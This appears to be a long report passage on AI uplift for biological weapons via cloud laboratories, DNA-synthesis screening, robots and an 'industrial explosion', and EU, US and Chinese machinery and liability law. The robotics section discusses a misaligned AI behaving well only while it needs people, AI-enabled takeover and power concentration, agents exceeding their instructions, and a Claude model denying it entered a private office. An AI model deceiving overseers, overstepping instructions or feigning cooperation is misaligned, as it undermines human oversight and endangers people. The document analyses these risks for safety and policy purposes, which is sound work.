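Purely digital tasks give another reason for caution. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice who asks a chatbot for help can misunderstand the answer or ask the wrong question. An agent that sends its own commands to the instruments avoids those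 errors, but it also removes a person whose doubts might have stopped the experiment.

### Why these trials don't cover automated equipment

All the participants in Active Site's trial worked by hand. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a good estimate of what happens when models work with tools that automate laboratory procedures. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

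Newer tests have not filled this gap. The AI developer Reflection tested whether its model helped novices plan, within five hours, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and compared it with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a small paper exercise that lacked statistical significance and did not capture tacit knowledge or access to equipment. The company's trials in real laboratories are at an early stage.

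A proper test of automation would need four groups, with and without AI, working by hand or with automated equipment. It would also have to be large, because so few novices succeed. Detecting a rise in the success rate from $p_1 = 6.6\%$ to $p_2 = 13.2\%$ with the usual 80% probability takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 317$$

people per group, or almost 1,270 in all. That is more than eight times as many as Active Site recruited, and half of them would need automated instruments for weeks.

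Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology could benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer.

### What a would-be attacker would still lack

Cloud laboratories are rare, as the forum post *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues. Its author worries that exaggerating the danger will alienate people whose help biosecurity needs. The post quotes the US government's definition, which requires diverse equipment, so a university department with one liquid handler doesn't qualify. *Documenting Cloud Labs* (Lee, Persaud and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, examines the facilities and their potential for misuse.

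A cloud laboratory also offers only the procedures its instruments can perform, and somebody has to buy the materials. Its staff may notice an odd request. The software records every step, which gives investigators far more evidence than a handwritten notebook would.

Moving a procedure from one laboratory to another is difficult too. Even within Ginkgo's own laboratory, GPT-5's cheapest protein recipe worked far worse in the robot's plates than in hand-filled tubes. A procedure copied from a published paper could fail in a cloud laboratory for similar reasons. But once someone has made it work there, the standardised equipment lets others repeat it without further skill.

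An automated laboratory can do only part of the work of building a weapon. Olvera points out that Active Site's trial used a simpler virus than influenza and did not cover spreading a pathogen, which has its own engineering problems.

Some of these obstacles will last longer than others. Companies are building more automated laboratories, and a main purpose of automation is to employ fewer people, so there will be fewer staff to notice anything odd. Records will remain useful as long as the person being investigated doesn't control them.

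### A cloud laboratory or a private bench?

An attacker could also buy automated equipment. This changes who supplies the skill and who is in a position to object.

| | Cloud laboratory | Privately owned automated bench |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the practical skill? | Mostly the staff | The owner, with whatever help a model gives |
| Who can refuse an experiment? | The operator | Nobody, unless a remote AI provider does |
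| Who keeps the records? | The operator | The owner, who can delete them |
| Who obtains the materials? | The operator or the customer | The owner |
| What does a beginner pay for? | Each experiment | The equipment, repairs and space |

A cloud laboratory demands less skill than a private automated bench, but more people watch how it is used. The owner of a private bench works unobserved but has to install it, calibrate it and clear its jams. At present that makes the bench a poor choice for a novice. It is a better choice for someone with training, though that person has less need of the automation.

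This could change as agents get better at setting up equipment and as shared specifications such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard spread. That would help thousands of honest laboratories, but it would also reduce the main disadvantage of using a private bench. Safeguards that depend on a cloud laboratory's staff would not cover private benches, while checks on materials would apply to both settings.

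### Which safeguards does the law require?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban these weapons under international law. The chemical convention has an organisation that inspects chemical plants, but the biological convention has no inspectors. The measures that would stop a particular experiment have more gaps than these bans. The table shows where those measures stood in the United States in December 2026.

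| Safeguard | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins | Required | Covers only what is on the list |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Required for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027 | Private buyers |
| Customer screening by cloud laboratories | Voluntary | No common standard |
| Review of submitted experiments | Voluntary | Harmless-looking steps can add up |
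| Restrictions on AI models | Mostly the developers' own policies | Models that users can download and alter |

**Customer screening.** Banks have to establish who their customers are, and cloud laboratories could do the same. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar three-tier system for biological AI tools, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules. Checks on identity and affiliation would stop an impostor more easily than an insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and he would have passed such checks.

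The peace research institute SIPRI (2025) points out that cloud laboratories complicate export controls. Those controls are simplest to apply when a good crosses a border, but a foreign customer of a cloud laboratory may send instructions and receive only data. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule that names cloud laboratory infrastructure, but according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, it would restrict American investment abroad, not who may use such a laboratory.

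A cloud laboratory receives the plan for every experiment before running it, so it can check the experiment as well as the customer's identity. *OmnyraCloud* (Mathew) presents a prototype that uses a language model to examine the whole workflow, because steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as running a heater with a vent closed.

*Agentic Economies* goes further and proposes an independent program that predicts whether a molecule requested by an agent would be toxic, halts suspicious orders and alerts a person. Feldman and colleagues doubt that software can do this, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. If they are right, screening will catch copies of known dangers but miss new ones.

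Rarity is a further problem. Suppose that one in 10,000 submitted experiments is malicious, and that a review catches 90% of malicious experiments and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. The share of flagged experiments that are malicious is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Staff would investigate more than a hundred innocent customers for each malicious one. That may be worthwhile when the harm could be enormous, but a company with impatient customers has a reason to loosen the filter, and no specific rule prohibits this.

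Many biological experiments need DNA that a company has made to order. DNA-synthesis screening checks the customer and compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It applies whether the DNA is going to a robot or a person, regardless of anyone's skill. It does nothing about chemical weapons, which don't need DNA.

Suppliers began screening voluntarily after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. On 5 November 2026 the White House made it a condition of federal funding. Recipients of life-science money must buy DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These must use screening software verified by NIST, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New DNA-making machines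 must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. A violation can cost an institution its funding, with up to five years of ineligibility, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that a future administration could revise it. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would have the Commerce Department regulate DNA suppliers directly, and a second bill is before the House. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening in June 2026.

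An American law would still leave other countries' suppliers unregulated. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* describes screening in Europe as largely voluntary and uneven. Many suppliers in poorer countries have no explicit duty to screen, according to *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign firms that want American customers may have to adopt American standards.

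**Restrictions on AI models.** The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training develop biological weapons. These safeguards are getting harder to defeat. UK AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier, but it also found weaknesses in every system it tested. The safeguards give no protection when someone uses an open-weight model without them.

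It is also hardest to get a model to refuse the right requests when harmful ones look like ordinary science. An agent that runs a cloud laboratory mostly gives routine commands to mix, heat and measure, and a developer who blocked everything that could conceivably be misused would block most of biology. The laboratory and the DNA supplier have information that the developer lacks, such as who is paying and where the product is going. They rarely share it with each other, partly because it is commercially confidential.

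*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports scientists' reactions to the new American policy on synthetic DNA. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed it as a start that will make misuse harder. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether NIST would get the money to carry it out. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one of many measures. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any future pandemic, natural or deliberate.

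## Would robots and factories make a misaligned AI more dangerous?

When somebody misuses an automated laboratory, a person supplies the harmful purpose. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could supply one itself. The argument that robots would make such a system more dangerous has three premises:

1. An AI without machines depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs.
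2. General-purpose robots could take over much of that work.
3. An AI that needs people less has less reason to keep their cooperation.

While the human bottleneck in the Gavalas case was the need for one person to help with one harmful act, this argument is about the labour of millions of people over many years.

### How strong are the premises?

The first premise is true today. People run the power stations, replace failed parts in data centres and make the chips, so an AI that wiped out these workers would soon stop running. But this dependence is only a limited restraint. An engineer at a power station supplies every data centre on the grid without knowing what the models there are doing. She would have to learn that something was wrong before she could refuse to work, and enough of her colleagues would have to join her for the refusal to matter. Dependence therefore discourages acts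 that would kill or scatter the workforce, such as starting a pandemic, much more than it discourages theft.

The second premise is a prediction. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defends it on the assumption that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because some of those jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. He adds that the hardware is good enough. Skilled people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

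Recent progress gives some reason to doubt the first half of this argument. Digi24's *Vor avea un impact economic uluitor*, a summary of an article in The Economist, reports that large language models have helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most important problems in mathematics, while robots still struggle to fold a sheet. Intellectual skill has not brought manual skill with it so far, although Binder could reply that today's models can't yet do every remote job either.

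Robots also need charging and repair. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to a McKinsey estimate in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The Figure robot at BMW's plant tended to overheat, and its tightly packed forearms were hard to repair. If robots replaced the staff of a power station but needed human mechanics, the AI would still depend on people. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind, the Hindustan Times reports. But assembling a robot from delivered parts is much easier than making its motors and chips from raw materials.

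Whether the third premise holds depends on how far ahead the AI plans. An AI focused only on its current task may not care whether it has electricity next month, so depending on people wouldn't restrain it. An AI that plans years ahead would have a reason to behave well for as long as it needed people. The most troubling part of the argument is that this good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards. But an AI that no longer needed people would have a reason to attack them only if it also had an aim that conflicted with their interests, such as a use for the same land or energy.

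### The industrial explosion

How soon an AI could do without people depends partly on how fast robots can multiply. Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, set out a fast scenario in its 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*. In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more robots and more automated factories, so physical output grows much faster than it does today.

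In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. In the first, AI directs human labour, for example by talking an untrained worker through a repair. This makes people more productive but leaves the AI as dependent on them as before. In the second, robots and factories build more robots and factories without human labour. The 2025 essay estimates that they could double about once a year with current technology. The third phase is atomically precise manufacturing, building objects by placing individual atoms, which no factory can do. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

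Binder reaches a similar figure for the second phase using a different method. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelting, for instance, needs electricity, ore and machining. He calculates that if the whole system made everything it needed, including its workers, it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years when he includes construction time.

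Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of its output. Building more factories would be pointless without people to staff them, but if factories could also build their workers, reinvesting much more would be worthwhile. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated, and reaching that point would take longer. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation about four. He accepts that cheap oil would run out, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. He thinks minerals are plentiful enough.

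All of this assumes AGI. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables show what the machines would need but not whether anyone can build machines that do the work.

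### From 82,000 humanoids to 10 million

Suppose the world starts with 82,000 humanoids, the number that manufacturers were forecast to ship in 2026. To reach 10 million, about twice the number of industrial robots now in use, that fleet would have to double

$$n = \log_2\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{82{,}000} \approx 6.9$$

times. At one doubling a year this takes about seven years, and at one every three months it takes about 21 months.

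The starting figure is probably too high. Manufacturers shipped just over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). But this hardly affects the result, because halving the starting figure adds only one doubling. The doubling time matters far more, and there is no good reason to expect it to stay constant.

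Global shipments of humanoid robots are currently doubling about every six months. They rose from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Small industries often grow this fast. Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів* reports that Bank of America expects growth to slow every year.

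| Year | Forecast shipments | Growth on the year before | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90,000 | – | – |
| 2027 | 250,000 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 2 times | 12 months |
| 2029 | 800,000 | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| 2030 | 1,200,000 | 1.5 times | 21 months |

These shipments add up to 2.84 million robots if none wear out. Other forecasts are lower. TechNode gives 500,000 shipments for 2030, and the research firm IDC expects just over 750,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%*.

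These are all sales forecasts, so they depend on customers. Counterpoint found that most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as theme parks and shops, while those in factories and warehouses were still being tested. Robots that serve the public do not help build more robots.

If robots did build robots, their doubling time would depend on how long they last. Let $b$ be the number of new robots that the system makes each year per existing robot, and $L$ the average working life in years. The doubling time is then

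$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{b - 1/L}$$

With $b = 0.9$ and a working life of five years, the fleet doubles in about a year. If the robots last only two years, doubling takes almost 21 months, and if they wear out after 13 months, the fleet doesn't grow at all. The durability of parts such as wiring therefore affects how fast the fleet can grow.

### What would slow the expansion?

Raw materials would not limit production of the first 10 million robots. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 600,000 tonnes, about as much as 400,000 cars. Doubling the number of robots ten more times would require roughly a thousand times as much material, and by then mines and power stations would have to expand too.

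The nearer limits are parts, data and factories. The bank J.P. Morgan names "hands, actuators, the brain, and production capacity" as the main bottlenecks, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026). The bank expects the US to produce 300,000 to 400,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035, which means production would take more than two years to double in that period. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) adds that progress depends on high-quality training data, which robot developers must largely collect themselves.

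Slow or unreliable robots also take longer to pay for themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock and replacing $30-an-hour labour would pay for itself in six weeks. Vedomosti reports that staff at a training centre in Liuzhou, China, complained in August 2026 that robots did simple jobs at about 20% of human speed. At that speed, Binder's robot would need about seven months, before counting supervision and repairs. Some robots do far better. AgiBot's G2 carried out 64,828 operations on an electronics line in 64 hours with a 99.99% success rate, or about six failures. However, Reuters found that a robot taught a job at one workstation failed at the next, where the equipment and lighting were slightly different.

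Permits and regulations would cause further delay. Binder thinks they can't stop the expansion for good, because a country that allowed the robots would grow rich and others would follow. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is reasonable for a growth forecast, but an extra five years could be extremely valuable to people trying to develop safeguards.

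### Do institutions set the pace?

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the bottleneck is human and organisational change more than AI capabilities. They set out this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the founding statement of their non-profit research organisation, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative, but they object that many forecasts treat regulation, professional habits and the inertia of large organisations as minor obstacles that a sufficiently capable AI will overcome. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the economic and social effects would take decades.

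History mostly supports those who expect robots to spread slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that technologies such as domestic electricity and container shipping each took more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world economy. Binder replies that AGI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or railways, and that people have already adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet.

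His comparison works better for software than for robots. Anyone can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a factory that wants humanoids has to install charging stations, set aside a repair area and connect the robots to its management systems. The head of the International Federation of Robotics told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants" (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*). Kapoor and his colleagues' view therefore looks more plausible for the next several years. It would become less plausible if AI systems could one day design, build and run a new factory themselves, since that factory would have no existing staff or habits to change.

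Although Kapoor and his colleagues expect slower change, they still want controls that prevent unintended actions even when an AI system is misaligned, better defences for critical infrastructure, and a society that can recover when those defences fail. They consider the ability to recover the most neglected of the three.

### Harm without robots, and machines with an off switch

A misaligned AI could do enormous damage without any robots. It could break into the computers that run a power grid, steal money, or get people to act for it, which even the Physical AI Safety Institute considers easier than using robots at present. Protecting computer systems is therefore more urgent than limiting the number of robots, and it also protects robots, because they run on software.

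But this objection covers only some of the danger. An AI that brought down the economy today would lose its supply of electricity and chips, so only a reckless or short-sighted system would do it on purpose. Robots matter most for harms that the AI would have to survive, and make little difference to the danger from a system that doesn't look ahead.

Machines are also easier to find than software. Someone can copy a model to a server on another continent, but a robot factory needs a large building, a grid connection and lorries full of parts. If an AI relied on such a factory, inspectors would have a physical site to inspect. Most of today's humanoids have batteries that last two to four hours, so they would stop within half a day if somebody cut the power to their chargers.

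Switching robots off gets harder as more depends on them. The owner of a theme park can shut down its robot guides and lose only an afternoon's income. A government that shut down the robots maintaining its power stations and delivering its food might do more damage than the fault it was trying to stop, so officials might hesitate until they were certain a shutdown was needed. If all the robots ran the same model, any replacements might have the same fault. An off switch protects people only if they can manage without the machines for a while. This is a reason to keep some trained staff and manual equipment even where robots are cheaper.

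Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would not hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. But if that task is essential and people can refuse to do it, it could still restrain an AI, which would need their cooperation even with robots doing the other 95% of the work.

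### Power without other people's consent

Robots could also concentrate power in one person, company or government, even if no AI is misaligned. Leaders have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, workers can strike, and officials can leak documents or resign. Robots that obey their controller would not resist in any of these ways.

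Binder argues that governments' need for citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has quietly supported political accountability. Rulers who live on oil revenue can more easily ignore their people, and he fears that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival, and it can turn that output into weapons without needing many soldiers. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in industrial growth, and whether one could still achieve industrial dominance after losing the race to AGI.

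The comparison with oil also gives some grounds for hope. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is one, so the effect of robots on a country may depend largely on how strong its institutions already are. A robot army would also need technicians for a long time, and they could refuse to work, although a ruler could watch and reward 1,000 technicians more easily than 100,000 soldiers.

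Spreading ownership would help less than it seems to, because a company that controlled the software updates could command 10 million robots even if each belonged to a different household. The market is already concentrated. Counterpoint found that the five largest makers accounted for 85% of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, and the top two for about 55%. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that anyone who controlled a large number of capable robots could be extremely difficult to dislodge.

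The remedies for these two dangers conflict. A robot that always obeys its owner is good protection against a misaligned AI, but it is also ideal for a dictator. Building robots to refuse some orders would restrain the dictator, but somebody has to decide which orders, and a mistake in that decision is itself a form of misalignment. Requiring several independent people to approve the most dangerous uses would address both problems, as long as no single person can change the rules.

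### Does evidence from software apply to machines?

OpenAI has published cases in which its software agents exceeded their instructions during real work. The planner in a robot is often the same kind of model, and it moves the robot with the same kind of function call that an agent uses to edit a file. If the model tends to read a narrow instruction as broad permission, putting it in a robot would not by itself correct that tendency. In the simulations by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a Claude model denied entering a private office, which is an early example of misconduct carrying over to a robot.

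The evidence applies much less to the vision-language-action model (VLA) beneath the planner. A VLA trained to imitate short movements never has to make long-term plans. It can injure someone by dropping a pan, but it is unlikely to scheme to escape human control. This distinction will become less useful if developers merge the planner and VLA into one large network, as some are beginning to do.

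Methods for detecting misaligned aims may not carry over to models that control robots. Researchers at the Physical AI Safety Institute found that concepts from the original vision-language model survive when developers turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), so some techniques for examining the model's internals may still help. They warn that many of those techniques may fail on action experts, the components that generate a robot's movements, when these use diffusion. By the Institute's count, companies have raised more than $18.7 billion for general-purpose robots and humanoids, while dedicated funding for the safety of the models that control them is close to zero. The Institute is seeking donations for this safety work, so it has a financial interest in the comparison.

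Acting through a robot also changes how often a bad tendency leads to harm. A software agent can try thousands of ways around a restriction in an hour, whereas a robot needs minutes for each attempt, and people may see it trying. If 1% of attempts succeed, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a robot that makes ten has less than a 10% chance. This protection weakens as more robots run the same model, since 100 robots making ten attempts each make 1,000 attempts in total.

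An agent that exceeds its instructions to get a job done may have no aim beyond that job. Such cases support the worry that robots will sometimes do more than their owners asked, but they are little evidence for the third premise, which requires an AI to track how much it still needs people and to change its behaviour when it no longer does.

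## What does the law require, and who is liable for harm?

Safety law sets out what a company must do before it sells a machine, and liability law determines who pays if the machine still injures someone. The European Union is changing both, with new liability rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026 and new machinery rules that apply from 20 January 2027.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

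The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and lists essential health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. The manufacturer assesses the risks, keeps technical records, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most machines, no outside body checks this work before the machine is sold.

If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space. The system must also record safety-related decisions made by software and keep the data for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it is about to do and why. A planner that issues function calls can do this fairly easily, but it is harder for a vision-language-action (VLA) model,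 which usually outputs only numbers. For any machine under wireless control, a lost connection must not create a hazard, which matters when the model runs in the cloud.

An outside body must assess a much narrower group of systems, those with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. For example, a neural network performs a safety function if it detects people and stops the arm. Moving brackets from a bin to a tray isn't a safety function, so the maker of a VLA that does this can argue that it needs no outside assessment, even if it keeps learning, as long as something else protects the people nearby.

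The law may therefore require more scrutiny of a small detector than of the large model that directs the arm. This is reasonable for collisions, because a bad movement does little harm if the detector stops the arm in time. It is less reasonable for semantic hazards, such as carrying water over an extension lead, because a detector that only detects people won't stop the arm.

It is also unclear what "self-evolving" means, because the regulation doesn't define the term, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. It could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones that developers train and then freeze. The regulation's introductory recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. The Commission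 is preparing non-binding guidance, but its drafting group had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

A frozen detector sold as a separate protective device may still need an outside assessment. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers may do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU recognises as a way of complying with a law. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), participants raised concerns that existing standards only partly covered the requirements on AI and cybersecurity.

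TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles, like those used in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, could be a regulated safety component. That is plausible if a company sells the file separately as a way to protect people. But a file of fixed limits doesn't learn, so the rule on self-evolving systems wouldn't apply to it.

The regulation excludes machines designed for military or police use, and those specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. A custom-built rig in a self-driving laboratory may qualify for the research exclusion, but a mass-produced liquid handler probably doesn't. Many household appliances, including robot vacuums, fall under other EU laws instead. It is debatable whether a household humanoid counts as such an appliance.

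### How the AI Act applies to machines

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, sets its most demanding product rules for "high-risk" systems. These rules were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery from August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering matters such as training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

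The amendment also redefines "safety component" to cover any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A VLA could meet the second condition, since a badly aimed arm can break someone's wrist. The exemption for AI used solely for automation or convenience doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health. But an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, which depends on the Machinery Regulation's narrower list. A VLA in a robot with conventional safety functions may therefore avoid the high-risk requirements even after 2028.

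European trade unions object to the change. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. It warns of a two-year gap without AI-specific safeguards. Compared with the original law, however, machinery loses only about a year of those safeguards, because the same amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions would also apply to a self-evolving brake from January 2027. But manufacturers keep those records to show authorities that the machine complies, and the regulation gives injured workers no right to see them.

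Standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI and had published only one harmonised standard. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, but most of those are still being developed.

### Who pays for defective software?

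The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It expressly covers software, including software that runs in the cloud, so the supplier of a vision-language-action (VLA) model can be liable in its own right. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot is liable for injuries caused by defects in the robot.

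A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

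The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very difficult with a neural network of several billion parameters. The directive therefore allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply, if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

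Only people can claim. A laboratory whose robot ruins its samples has to rely on its contract or on other national law.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security duties for products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The Unitree flaws that researchers disclosed in 2025 would have triggered this duty only if somebody had used them in an attack. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also ensure that products have no known exploitable flaws when sold, protect them against unauthorised access and normally fix flaws for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must release security fixes separately from new features, so a factory could fix a flaw without also accepting a new VLA.

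The Machinery Regulation has its own rules against tampering with safety software. Many position papers called for the European Commission to delay these rules until the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, but in April 2026 the Commission foresaw no delay.

### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots. Federal law instead requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power during repairs apply. The American version of ISO 10218, called R15.06, is voluntary, but ignoring it may count against a company in court, because a court can treat the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

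The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates household robots, and companies must promptly tell it about defects that could create a substantial hazard. State law mostly governs compensation, and states differ on whether software counts as a product. In the Gavalas case, Google argues that product defect law covers only tangible things. A robot's maker can't easily make that argument about the robot, but a separate company that supplied the robot's model might make it about the model.

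China's national standards are either mandatory, labelled GB, or recommended, labelled GB/T. In early 2026, a technical committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robot standards that covers components, whole robots, applications, safety and ethics. The framework is a plan for writing standards and doesn't bind manufacturers, but general law does. Under the Civil Code, producers are liable for damage from defective products and must warn customers or recall a product if they discover a defect after sale.

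| Rule | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | From 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk AI requirements for EU machinery | Once the Commission adopts them | By 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Through national laws | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Reporting since September 2026, most other duties from December 2027 |
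| Harmonised standards and Commission guidance | No, though following the standards makes compliance easier to show | – |
| US employers' safety duties and state liability law | Yes | In force |
| R15.06 in the United States | No, unless a contract or local rule requires it | – |
| Chinese framework for humanoid standards | No | Published in 2026 |

### A broken wrist on the factory floor

Suppose a factory starts using a new robot in March 2027. One firm made the arm and another supplied the vision-language-action model (VLA). An integrator combined them, added a gripper and set the limits. The integrator's risk assessment allows 0.6 metres a second near people, but its engineer typed 1.6. A worker tells the robot, "Pass me that bracket, quickly." The VLA commands 1.4 metres a second, which the arm's controller permits, and the arm breaks a colleague's wrist. At that speed, the arm has more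 than five times the kinetic energy it would have at the intended limit.

Under EU law, the integrator is in the weakest legal position. An arm with no gripper and no task is usually "partly completed machinery", so the integrator that turns it into a working robot is the manufacturer of the finished machine. The colleague could show that the robot moved faster than its risk assessment allowed. If that speed broke a mandatory safety requirement, the court would presume a defect. If a broken wrist is a typical result of such a defect, the court would also presume that the defect caused the injury.

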